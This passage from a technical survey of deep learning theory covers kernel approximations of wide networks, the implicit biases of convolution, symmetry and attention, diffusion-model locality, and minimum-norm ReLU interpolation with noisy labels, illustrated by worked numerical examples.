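For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues measured the kernel's three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction is almost constant, so a wide network learns the overall level of the labels about 42 times as fast as the next component. They then trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the starting function only in the second component. The wider networks followed the predicted path more closely. The narrower ones learned faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training.

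### Formulas for the average test error

The eigenvalues also predict how well a kernel method does with *n* examples. Several groups have derived an approximate formula for its average test error. Its first step is to find the number κ for which

λ₁/(λ₁ + κ) + λ₂/(λ₂ + κ) + … = *n*

Each term on the left, written *L*ᵢ, is the fraction of component *i* that the method learns on average. No fraction can exceed 1, and together they add up to the number of examples. If *vᵢ* is the size of component *i* in the target and σ² is now the variance of the label noise, the expected squared test error is

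[(1 − *L*₁)² *v*₁² + (1 − *L*₂)² *v*₂² + … + σ²] × *n* / (*n* − *L*₁² − *L*₂² − …)

Suppose ten strong components have eigenvalue 1, a thousand weak ones have eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 50 noiseless training examples. Then κ is about 0.024, and the method learns 97.7% of each strong component and 4.0% of each weak one. The test error is about 0.07% of the target's average square if the target contains only strong components, and about 119% if it contains only weak ones, which is worse than always predicting zero.

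To apply the formula to real data, researchers need the eigenvalues and the target's components. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a shortcut for kernels that do not change when all the inputs are rotated together, including those of wide fully connected networks. They approximate the eigenfunctions by Hermite polynomials, a standard family that starts with 1, *z* and (*z*² − 1)/√2, where *z* is the rescaled position of an input along one of the main directions of variation in the data. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is a constant set by its total degree, multiplied by the variance of each direction raised to the polynomial's degree in that direction. If one direction has a tenth of another's variance, its linear polynomial therefore has a tenth of the eigenvalue, and its quadratic polynomial has a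 hundredth.

Karkada and colleagues proved this approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. It also worked well for images from ImageNet, CIFAR-5m (an enlarged CIFAR-10) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They accurately predicted how test error falls as training examples are added, using only the covariances of the data and a polynomial description of the target. The approximation was worse for handwritten digits and tabular data, which are less Gaussian.

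Those error curves are for kernel regression, though, not trained networks. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks whose features did change, and measured the training time until the squared error fell to 0.1. The eigenvalues predicted the order in which the networks learned different polynomials, but the time grew like 1/√λ, where λ is the polynomial's eigenvalue, whereas a fixed kernel implies 1/λ. If one polynomial's eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller than another's, it therefore takes about 100 times as long to learn, instead of 10,000 times.

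The error formulas also give only averages, whereas the predictor gives the output at a particular untested input.

### Where a fixed kernel falls short

Whether a very wide network trains lazily depends on how its output is scaled. If the one-layer network above divides its output by *m* instead of √*m*, changing one parameter by 1 changes the output by only about 1/*m*. The parameters must then each move by about 1 to change the output by 1, so the features change however wide the network is. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect of scaling at a finite width by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three, varying only a multiplier on the output. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell but the weights barely moved. With 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three units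 being imitated.

Features that adapt can save a great deal of data. Suppose each input is a random list of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. The learner does not know which two, and there are 4,950 possible pairs. A kernel predictor that starts at zero is always a combination of the *n* functions *K*(*x*, *x*₁), …, *K*(*x*, *x*ₙ), and these do not depend on the labels. The 4,950 possible targets are uncorrelated and all have an average square of 1. Combinations of *n* functions can capture at most a total of *n* out of their combined 4,950, so the squared error, averaged over the possible targets, is at least

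1 − *n*/4,950

With 1,000 examples, the error is at least 80% of the error from always predicting zero, and reducing it to 10% takes at least 4,455 examples. Because the kernel of a wide fully connected network treats all 100 positions alike, the same bound holds for each pair, on average over random training sets. The labels contain enough information to do far better. A wrong pair matches each label with probability one half, so in a search through all the pairs with just 30 examples, the chance that any wrong pair matches every label is less than 1 in 200,000.

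This argument shows that the kernel needs more data than necessary, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds the pair. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that trained networks learn the relevant features and need fewer examples than kernel methods when inputs are Gaussian and targets depend on only a few directions. They say fixed-kernel predictions often overestimate how much data a network needs. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) stays close to the lazy regime, so the fixed kernel may describe some later stages of training better than the initial one.

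### Kernels measured during and after training

In an ordinary network, the kernel can change a lot during training. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) measured the kernel for 100 handwritten digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, ten per class. Before training, the gradients of images from different classes were mixed together. After training, images of the same class had similar gradients, and images of different classes had nearly unrelated ones.

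A version of the kernel formula survives these changes. Domingos showed in 2020 that any differentiable model trained with infinitely small steps satisfies an exact equation, which for half the squared error reads

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + the sum over examples of ∫ *K*ₜ(*x*, *xᵢ*) × (*yᵢ* − *f*ₜ(*xᵢ*)) d*t*

where *K*ₜ and *f*ₜ are the kernel and the network's function at time *t*. The integral of *K*ₜ over training is the path kernel. In the equation, the error on each example at each moment determines how much the kernel at that moment counts. Guo and colleagues extended the result to stochastic gradient descent, momentum and Adam. Their versions describe the output averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error that shrinks with the step size, and they require networks that are smooth in their parameters, which again excludes ReLU.

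The diagonal linear network from earlier, whose weights are differences of two squares, shows how much the choice of kernel matters. Its kernel is

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = 4 × [(*a*₁² + *b*₁²) *x*₁*x*₁′ + (*a*₂² + *b*₂²) *x*₂*x*₂′]

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are now the two features of a single input. With a starting size of 0.1 and the training input (1, 2) with label 5, the trained network outputs −2.11 at (2, −1). The predictor gives different answers depending on when the kernel is measured:

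| Kernel | Value between (1, 2) and (2, −1) | Value of (1, 2) with itself | Prediction at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| After training | −18.1 | 39.4 | −2.30 |
| Along the whole path | changes | changes | −2.11 |

The final kernel comes close because the second feature's parameters have grown far more than the first's, and the kernel reflects that growth. It is not exact because using it means assuming that those parameters were large throughout training.

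A kernel measured after training can also help identify unfamiliar inputs. Guo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on printed ones. It recognised 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well and 6, 7 and 9 poorly, and accuracy tended to be higher where the printed digits' gradients resembled those of the training digits. In a smaller experiment, they trained a ReLU network with six hidden units on the line *y* = 2*x* + 1, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. One unit started with a threshold of 2, so no training example ever activated it or changed its parameters. For inputs above 2, the unit activates and adds an untrained contribution to the output. Comparing the training and test gradients reveals the problem, because the test gradients contain directions that no training gradient has.

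The path kernel, however, is poorly suited to forecasting, because calculating it requires the parameters at every stage of training, and anyone who has those can run the finished network on the input in question. The equation can then help explain which training examples pushed the output up or down. The fixed kernel is more useful for prediction because researchers can calculate it before training and apply it to untested inputs. The path-kernel equation also holds for each training run separately, so two runs with different seeds can both satisfy it and still disagree at an untested input.

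## What convolution, symmetry and attention build in

Changing a network's architecture can change which function training selects, even when the set of available functions stays the same. The clearest proof concerns networks without nonlinear operations. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of building a linear classifier. In a fully connected network, each connection between two layers has its own weight. A convolutional network applies the same list of weights, called a filter, at every position along the input. Without nonlinear operations, both networks compute a weighted sum β · *x* of the features, and both can produce any β.

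Gradient descent still leads the two networks to different classifiers. The fully connected network approaches the L2 maximum-margin direction whatever its depth, while the convolutional network favours weights β with few frequencies.

Any list of numbers is a sum of waves, and its Fourier coefficients give the amount of each wave. Convolution multiplies these coefficients, so an *L*-layer convolutional network builds each coefficient of β as a product of *L* numbers, one per layer. As with other homogeneous networks, gradient descent on separable data favours small parameters. The cheapest way to make a coefficient of size *c* is to use *L* equal factors of size *c*^(1/*L*), and their squares add up to *L* × *c*^(2/*L*). Over all frequencies, the network therefore favours a small value of

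|β̂₁|^(2/*L*) + |β̂₂|^(2/*L*) + …

where the β̂ᵢ are the Fourier coefficients of β. With two layers this is the L1 norm of the coefficients. Compare a β that has a single coefficient of 1 with another that has four coefficients of 1/2. Both have the same Euclidean length, but the second costs 2 times as much in a two-layer network, about 2.8 times as much with four layers, and almost 4 times as much in a very deep one. In a fully connected network the corresponding cost depends only on the Euclidean length, which is why depth makes no difference there.

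In the earlier example, the training input is (1, 2) with label +1. With two features, the weights have only two frequency components, their sum and their difference. The fully connected network ends in the direction (1, 2), and the two-layer convolutional network ends in the direction (1, 1), which uses only the sum. At the untested input (3, −2), the fully connected network's score is −1 and the convolutional network's is +1, so they predict opposite classes.

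With three or more layers, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the penalty. In this example, the direction (−1, 1), which uses only the difference, also qualifies and gives (3, −2) a score of −5. The proof also assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights settle into a direction, that the network has one output and that the filters are as long as the input. Filters in practice are much shorter, which can change the bias in ways that Gunasekar and colleagues did not work out.

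*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) reports a numerical test on 200 random examples with 100 features, labelled by a weight vector with four non-zero frequencies. Over nine runs, the deeper convolutional networks came close to that vector, while one-layer networks stayed near the maximum-margin solution. Large coefficients grew faster than small ones during training, as larger weights do in a diagonal network with small initial weights.

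### Equivariance as a guarantee

Convolution also has a property that does not depend on training. An operation *M* is equivariant to a transformation *g* if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way:

*M*(*gx*) = *g* *M*(*x*)

A function is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input does not change the output. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the input shifts the layer's output by the same amount. If the network then averages each feature over all positions (global average pooling), the whole classifier is invariant to shifts.

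Such a classifier must give a shifted photograph the same label as the original, even for shifts that nobody has tested. This follows from the network's architecture and holds for any weights, so an engineer can rely on it without knowing which interpolator training selected. If the classifier mislabels a photograph, it also mislabels the shifted copies. But many networks pad the borders of an image with zeros, which breaks exact equivariance, and a fully connected last layer removes the invariance.

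*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) tested a guarantee of this kind for rotations, using small world models, which turn an observation into an internal code and predict how the code will change after an action. In the equivariant version, rotating the scene and the action rotates both the predicted code and the true one. Rotation preserves distances, so the prediction error must be the same in every orientation.

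Wang trained the models on a limited range of orientations and divided the error in the worst unseen range by the error in the range used for training. The figures are medians over five random seeds:

| Setting | Equivariant network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| Three dimensions | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Three dimensions, with shifts as well | 1.00 | 24.8 |

In the worst seed, the last ratio reached 157, which Wang attributes to unfamiliar positions rather than rotations. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies of the data (augmentation) lowered its ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46. That may be enough for many purposes, but augmentation, like building the symmetry into the network, requires the engineer to know the symmetry beforehand.

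The ratio of 1.00 follows from the theorem, so Wang counts it as a check on the code and treats the ordinary network's failure as the finding. A constant error can still be large, and in three dimensions it was about 0.43, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change. The guarantee also requires the world to have the symmetry. When Wang broke it, the equivariant model's error on unseen orientations rose but stayed below the ordinary network's, even when the symmetry was more than half broken. This is a laptop-scale study by a single author, so the theorem is more certain than the size of the ordinary network's failure.

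### When a network has to learn the symmetry

Engineers often don't know the relevant symmetry or can't build it in. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether a network that has seen many objects from every angle can learn that rotation doesn't change what an object is, and apply this to an object it has seen from only some angles. They used handwritten digits in eight rotations, training on all eight for nine digits but leaving out the upright pose of the tenth. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on ordinary test images and much worse on the missing pose. Training for more than a thousand passes through the data did not help.

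Their explanation uses the fixed kernel of a very wide network. Suppose there are two digits, labelled +1 and −1, and we arrange their rotated images in a circle so that the digits alternate. If the kernel value of two images depends only on how far apart they are on the circle, the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are waves, and the alternating labels form the fastest wave. When one image is missing from training, the error of the kernel prediction there is

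(1/λ_fast) / (average of 1/λ over all the waves)

where the λs are the eigenvalues. An error above 1 means the wrong class. With two poses of each digit and a kernel value of 1 between each image and itself, the formula gives:

| Kernel value between poses of the same digit | Kernel value between different digits | Error at the missing image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
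| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

The error depends only on how much the digits differ from each other and how much the poses of one digit resemble each other, and it falls as either increases. The architecture fixes the kernel values before training, so a lazily trained network does not learn about rotation from seeing other digits in every rotation. Using more angles does help, because it makes neighbouring poses more alike. Perin and Deny found that accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually with the number of angles, without the jump one would expect if the network had learned the rule.

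As the kernel value between two poses approaches 1, the error goes to zero. Global average pooling achieves this for shifts, and Perin and Deny's pooled convolutional network had no error on missing shifts. With a fully connected last layer instead of pooling, the network did not generalise well to them. The pooled network had a low error on missing rotations, but the theory does not guarantee this low error.

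Real digits do not alternate so neatly, so Perin and Deny averaged parts of the kernel matrix to make the formula apply. The formula still tracked the exact kernel error across many pairs of digits, and roughly matched trained networks of ordinary width. They do not rule out that networks in rich training could learn a symmetry. But a general preference for smooth functions would not be enough to learn it, because an upside-down 4 can be closer in its pixels to a 6 than to an upright 4.

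### Predicting individual generated images

So far we have used the built-in structure to work out how outputs at different inputs are related. In one family of nonlinear networks, it nearly determines the outputs themselves. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Engineers train it by adding noise to real images and having the network estimate the added noise.

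The best possible estimate has an exact formula. Given a noisy image *z*, each training image *a*ᵢ (scaled down as the noising process requires) receives a weight proportional to

e^(−|*z* − *a*ᵢ|² / 2*s*²)

where *s* is the noise level, and the best guess at the clean image is the weighted average. Suppose that *z* has squared distances of 10 and 12 from two training images. With *s*² = 1 the weights are 73% and 27%. With *s*² = 0.1 and the same distances, the nearer image outweighs the other by about 22,000 to 1. As the noise falls, the process therefore settles on a single training image. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly could only copy, so any new image comes from a failure to reach the minimum.

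Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived the best estimate for a network that is local and equivariant to shifts. Locality means that the estimate at each pixel depends only on a small square patch around it. The formula keeps its form, but each pixel has its own weights, computed by comparing its patch with patches from the training images. Because of equivariance, those patches can come from any position. Where the patch includes zero padding, the padding reveals how far the pixel is from the border, and the comparison is limited to patches at the same distance from the border.

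Different parts of the picture can now end up matching different training images. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, every pixel ends with the colour at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of three by three pixels. Each pixel in a finished image is then black or white, matching the majority of the patch around it. Any arrangement of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meets this condition, so two training images can produce a huge number of new ones.

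To test the theory, they gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They used two convolutional architectures, ResNet and UNet, and four collections of small images. The table gives the median *r*² over 100 starting noises for this formula and for the unrestricted formula, which only copies training images. An *r*² of 1 is a perfect match with the network's images.

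| Images | ResNet, local theory | ResNet, copying | UNet, local theory | UNet, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

These results are from networks that removed the noise in 150 steps. With 20 steps, the agreement was somewhat lower in most cases, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

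The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form in one part of the picture regardless of how many there are elsewhere.

For faces, the UNet figure of 0.90 comes from the version of the theory without equivariance; the equivariant version reached 0.85. A UNet can use the whole image to determine a pixel's position, which is useful when eyes and mouths always appear in the same places. The ResNet's receptive field covers at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32 by 32 image. It would have been hard to predict that the UNet would use position on faces but not on the other three collections.

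This is an unusually strong result for the fourth premise because it predicts individual outputs of nonlinear networks, not just an average error. The theory does rely on one measurement from the trained network, the size of the patch, which shrinks as the noise is removed. Kamb and Ganguli could not predict this size, so they calibrated it on the network. After that, the theory needs only the training images and the starting noise. The test noises came from the same distribution that the models always start from, so the agreement does not show how the networks would respond to an unusual starting point.

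Many image generators also use self-attention, which lets every position draw on every other position and so violates locality. For a ready-made UNet with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median *r*² was 0.77 for the local theory and 0.48 for copying. In the largest group of cases, the network's image resembled the theory's patchwork but had a coherent object separated from the background. The local theory does not explain how attention produces that object.

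### Whether locality comes from the architecture or the data

A good prediction does not prove that the architecture causes the locality. Lukoianov and colleagues argued in 2025 that the locality comes from the statistics of the images (cited in the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, 2026). The Wiener filter, the best linear method for removing noise, illustrates how this could happen.

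A Wiener filter splits an image into the main patterns of variation in the data and multiplies each pattern by

*v* / (*v* + *s*²)

where *v* is the pattern's variance in clean images. In natural images, broad and smooth patterns have the largest variance. When the noise is strong, only these survive, and estimating them means averaging over a wide area. When the noise is weak, nearly every factor is close to 1, so each pixel mostly keeps its own value. The useful neighbourhood shrinks as the noise falls, much as in the trained networks, though nothing in the filter forces it to be local.

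The data alone cannot explain a model's outputs, however. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that several architectures trained on the same 1,000 face images each produced a distinct distribution of pictures. Locality alone cannot explain this result either, so a forecast of a new model's outputs would need to account for both the data and the architecture.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) instead describes the architecture as determining the set of possible functions and the optimiser as selecting one of them. The linear networks at the start of this section show that this description is incomplete. They could represent the same functions and were trained with the same optimiser, but they learned different classifiers because convolution changed how the parameters produced each function.

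### Transformers and low sensitivity

Researchers have found that transformers are biased towards functions with low sensitivity. Locality describes their bias poorly, because they rely on attention throughout. For a function *f* that takes *n* bits and outputs 0 or 1, the sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ inputs.

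The majority of three bits has sensitivity 0 at 000 and 111 and sensitivity 2 at the other six inputs, an average of 1.5. The parity of *n* bits, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd, has sensitivity *n* at every input. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness and relates it to other measures of complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree. A preference for low-sensitivity functions is therefore a simplicity bias.

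Bhattamishra and colleagues found this preference in experiments, and *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason. A transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must lie in a very sharp minimum. Attention takes weighted averages over the input, so a single bit among many usually has little influence, and every bit can matter only if the weights are extreme or finely balanced. Gradient descent has difficulty settling in sharp minima, as the earlier discussion of step size showed.

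*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves the stronger result that, for long enough inputs, almost every setting of a transformer's parameters gives a function with sensitivity zero at some input. By contrast, about 37% of all Boolean functions on *n* bits have no such input when *n* is large. In a randomly chosen function, each of the 2ⁿ inputs has sensitivity zero with probability 1/2ⁿ, so there is one such input on average.

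The theorem also rules out some very simple functions. For example, FIRST, which returns the first bit, has sensitivity 1 at every input, so transformers should be practically unable to learn it. But in the same paper's experiments, they do learn it at practical input lengths. A proof about sufficiently long inputs can therefore give the wrong forecast for the lengths people use. The experiments did find, however, that the general preference for low sensitivity persists after training.

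The preference can also lead a transformer away from the right function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies training on inputs with random errors, where the labels still belong to the correct inputs. Suppose the label is 1 only when three bits are all 1, the bits are fair coin tosses, and each bit is recorded wrongly with probability 25%. If the recorded bits are 111, the true bits are 111 with probability 0.75³, or about 42%, so the best guess is 0. The best rule for the noisy data is therefore to answer 0 every time. This rule has sensitivity zero, but it gives the wrong answer for 111 when the input has no errors.

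For many functions of a few bits, the rule that predicts best from noisy inputs is less sensitive to changes in the input than the true function, and transformers are also biased toward less sensitive rules. *Trapped by simplicity* reports that transformers generally fail to recover such functions from noisy inputs, though they succeed on several commonly studied ones. LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, also fail, but because they overfit the training data.

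## What the learned function does between training points

For a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, researchers can describe almost everything the learned function does between neighbouring training points, provided that training ends with the smallest weights that fit the data. Adding a small penalty on the sum of squared weights, known as weight decay, roughly achieves this. Gradient descent without a penalty often leads to small weights too, but Vardi and Shamir showed that it doesn't always reach the smallest.

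### Small weights mean small changes of slope

The function computed by a network of this kind consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. A hidden unit *v* × max(0, *wx* + *b*) contributes one kink, at *x* = −*b*/*w*, where the slope changes by |*vw*|. Many pairs of weights give the same kink, and their size, measured as (*v*² + *w*²)/2, is smallest when *v* and *w* are equal in magnitude. For a slope change of 4, weights of 4 and 1 give (4² + 1²)/2 = 8.5, while weights of 2 and 2 give (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. In general, the smallest value that can produce a kink equals its change of slope.

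Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved the general version. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the smallest possible half-sum of squared weights for a function *f* is

max( ∫ |*f*″(*x*)| d*x* , |*f*′(−∞) + *f*′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total change of slope. The other term involves the slopes at the far ends. It disappears if the network can add a straight line *ax* + *c* without a penalty, which we assume from here on.

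The lines joining the training points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 4) have slopes 0, 1 and 3. Any fit through these points therefore has a total change of slope of at least 3, and a fit whose slope only rises from 0 to 3 achieves this minimum. A fit that goes up to 1 at *x* = 1.5 and then levels off before climbing again has slopes 0, 2, 0 and 3, for a total change of 7. A fit that dips to −0.5 at *x* = 1.5 has slopes 0, −1 and 3, for a total change of 5.

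A curve whose slope never falls bends only upwards. At *x* = 1.5 it cannot lie above 0.5, the value of the line from (1, 0) to (2, 1). It also cannot lie below the inward extensions of the two outer lines, *y* = 0 and *y* = 3*x* − 5, and the higher of these at *x* = 1.5 is 0. Every minimum-norm interpolator therefore predicts a value between 0 and 0.5 there, and at least one of them predicts each value in that range.

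Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, described all the minimum-norm interpolators for any data set by comparing them with the straight lines that join neighbouring training points. The function's shape between two neighbouring points depends on how the slope of these lines changes at each point. If the slope increases at both points, the function bends upwards between them and stays between the joining line and the extended lines from either side. If the slope decreases at both, the function bends downwards and stays between the same lines. If the slope increases at one point and decreases at the other, or does not change at one of them, the function is exactly the joining line.

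This bounds the error at every input in the range of the data, not just on average. The learned function is never steeper than the steepest joining line, and so never steeper than the true function at its steepest. Hanin showed that if the true function changes by at most *L* per unit of input, and *m* exact training points are evenly spaced across the interval from 0 to 1, the error is at most 2*L*/*m* everywhere in that interval. With *L* = 1 and a thousand points, this is 0.002. No method that uses only *L* and the data can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

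### Which curve training picks

The rule allows a range of values, and real training runs do end at different places in it. Savarese and colleagues trained two networks, one with 20 hidden units and one with 100, on the same ten points with very weak weight decay. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but learned visibly different functions.

Penalising the biases along with the weights removes the ambiguity, as Boursier and Flammarion (2023) showed in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*. A kink at position *t* then costs its change of slope multiplied by √(1 + *t*²). In the four-point example, joining the dots puts a kink of size 1 at *x* = 1 and one of size 2 at *x* = 2, for a cost of √2 + 2√5 ≈ 5.89. A single kink of size 3 at *x* = 5/3 costs √34 ≈ 5.83. The outer lines fix the average position of the kinks at 5/3, and √(1 + *t*²) curves upwards, so any spreading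 of the kinks around that average costs more. The unique winner is

*f*(*x*) = max(0, 3*x* − 5)

which predicts 0 at *x* = 1.5.

The single kink's advantage is under 1%, and it depends on where zero falls on the input axis. If we add 100 to every input, the advantage shrinks to about 0.0000003 out of a total of 305. A difference that small seems unlikely to affect an ordinary training run.

Very wide networks in lazy training choose a smooth curve instead. In his lecture *Deep Learning*, Montúfar (2024) sets out a theorem for networks trained by gradient descent with small steps and no weight decay. As the number of hidden units grows, the trained function approaches the curve *g* that fits the data and minimises

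∫ (*g*″(*x*) − *f*₀″(*x*))² / ζ(*x*) d*x*

where *f*₀ is the function before training and ζ depends on how the engineer draws the starting weights and biases. Squaring makes a sharp kink far more expensive than a gradual bend. Suitable uniform starting distributions make ζ constant, which gives a cubic spline. Standard normal ones make it proportional to 1/(1 + *x*²)², so that bending is cheapest near zero. If *f*₀ is zero, the four points then have these predictions:

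| What training minimises | Prediction at *x* = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Squared weights, biases free | anything from 0 to 0.5 |
| Squared weights and biases | 0 |
| Squared bending, uniform start | 0.275 |
| Squared bending, normal start | about 0.155 |

So an engineer can calculate the value if they know the training method, but can at best bound it from the data alone. It is unclear which row describes ordinary training at moderate width. Hanin considers it plausible, but not obvious, that gradient descent with a penalty that fades to zero ends at a minimum-norm interpolator. He also cites a proof that, under some assumptions, stochastic gradient descent with noise added to the labels favours exactly the same set of functions.

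### Several inputs

With two or more inputs, a hidden unit folds the function along a whole line or plane. The network therefore can't adjust its behaviour between two training points without also affecting distant regions, and the training points no longer have an order that determines which ones are neighbours. There is still a formula for the total amount of folding, using the Radon transform, which adds up a function over lines or planes. But as *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) points out, such formulas do not by themselves determine which function a finite set of class labels selects.

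A bound on the average error still holds. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (Li, Shi and Zhou, 2026) considers exact labels from a target function on a ball, and a norm that gives less weight to units active only near the edge. Let *h* be the largest distance from any input in the ball to its nearest training input. For small enough *h*, the root-mean-square error of a minimum-norm ReLU interpolator is at most a constant times *h*^(3/4) times the norm of the target. The same rate holds for any fit whose norm is within a fixed multiple of the target's, so training does not have to find the exact minimum.

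The rate is also the best possible for the worst target, provided that no training input lies too close to the edge. Halving the bound requires *h* to shrink by a factor of about 2.5, and the number of examples needed to cover a *d*-dimensional ball grows like 1/*h*ᵈ. That means about 2.5 times as many examples when *d* is 1, 10,000 times as many when *d* is 10, and 10⁴⁰ times as many when *d* is 100. Large training steps, which favour flat minima, do not avoid the problem, according to *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025). Image classifiers work even though *d* is in the thousands, so their success must depend on something more specific than a small norm and densely packed examples.

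### When the labels are noisy

The discussion so far assumed exact labels. An interpolator also reproduces any noise in the labels, and the harm this does varies widely. In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues proposed three categories of overfitting, based on the test error as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error falls to the lowest level that any predictor could reach, tempered if it settles at some finite level above that, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. A predictor that copies the label of the nearest training example shows tempered overfitting. Its squared error is about twice the lowest possible, because the noise in the copied label adds to the noise in the new one.

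For linear regression, Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*, from 2020, when the minimum-norm solution overfits benignly. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their main directions of variation. For each *k*, define two measures of how many directions effectively remain after the first *k*:

*r*ₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

*R*ₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

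If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both measures equal their number. Now let *k*\* be the smallest *k* for which *r*ₖ is at least a constant multiple of the number of examples *n*. For well-behaved data and label noise of variance σ², fitting the noise adds

σ² × (*k*\*/*n* + *n*/*R*ₖ\*)

to the expected squared error, up to constant factors. Overfitting is benign if *r*₀/*n*, *k*\*/*n* and *n*/*R*ₖ\* all go to zero as *n* grows. In words, the inputs need a few strong directions, which carry the signal, and far more weak directions than there are examples, with a total variance that is small compared with *n* times the largest single variance. The solution then hides the noise in the weak directions, each of which takes a tiny share and hardly affects a new prediction. Double descent has the same cause.

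Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the inputs have variance 1 in ten directions and 0.0001 in a million others. Then *k*\* is 10, *R*ₖ\* is a million, and the noise term is about 0.011σ². The formula for average test error in the section on kernels gives nearly the same value, 0.009σ². If the weak variance is instead concentrated in 2,000 directions of variance 0.05, the total variance is unchanged, but that formula gives an extra error of about 1.0σ², so the noise adds about a hundred times as much error.

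### Spikes between noisy points

A network with a single input has no extra input dimensions to absorb noise. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) analysed the minimum-norm interpolator with penalised biases, for training inputs drawn at random from an interval. They found that the type of overfitting depends on the error measure.

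Connecting neighboring training points with straight lines leads to tempered overfitting, because each prediction lies between two noisy labels. The minimum-norm network, however, tends to use fewer kinks, so it can overshoot the labels. Take the training points (0, 0), (0.01, 1), (1.01, 1) and (1.02, 0). The first two lie on a line of slope 100, and the last two on a line of slope −100. The minimum-norm network follows the first line until it meets the second at *x* = 0.51, where it predicts 51, even though all four labels are 0 or 1.

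A tall spike needs a wide gap with a close pair of points on each side. If the spacing within the wider of the two pairs is *t*, the spike's height is proportional to 1/*t*. The chance that both spacings are below some small *t* is proportional to *t*², so the average of the height's *p*th power involves the integral of *t*^(1 − *p*) near zero, which is finite only if *p* is less than 2. The theorem has the same dividing line. When error is the average of |prediction − label|ᵖ, overfitting is tempered for *p* from 1 up to 2, with a limit that grows like 1/(2 − *p*), and catastrophic for *p* = 2 and above. The same function's overfitting is therefore tempered under absolute error (*p* = 1) but catastrophic under squared error, which most people use for regression.

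The result also depends on how the inputs are spaced, how the error is averaged, and whether the task is classification. On an evenly spaced grid, no two points are unusually close, and overfitting is tempered for every *p*. With random inputs, even the absolute error is infinite when averaged over all possible training sets, because a few of those sets have two very close points at one end, and the steep line through them continues to the edge of the interval. In classification, only the sign of the output counts, so the height of a spike hardly matters. Joshi and colleagues cite a parallel result by Kornowski and colleagues that overfitting is tempered in classification.

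This is less discouraging for predicting untested behaviour than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Most predictions are about as good as those from joining the training points with straight lines, and anyone with the training data can find in advance where the spikes will occur. The spikes arise when training requires an exact fit. If training instead balances the fit against the size of the weights, the error falls to the lowest possible level under mild conditions.

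### Small changes chosen to cause an error

A classifier with an excellent test score may still misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make it fail. In some settings, the bias towards large margins produces both the good score and the vulnerability.

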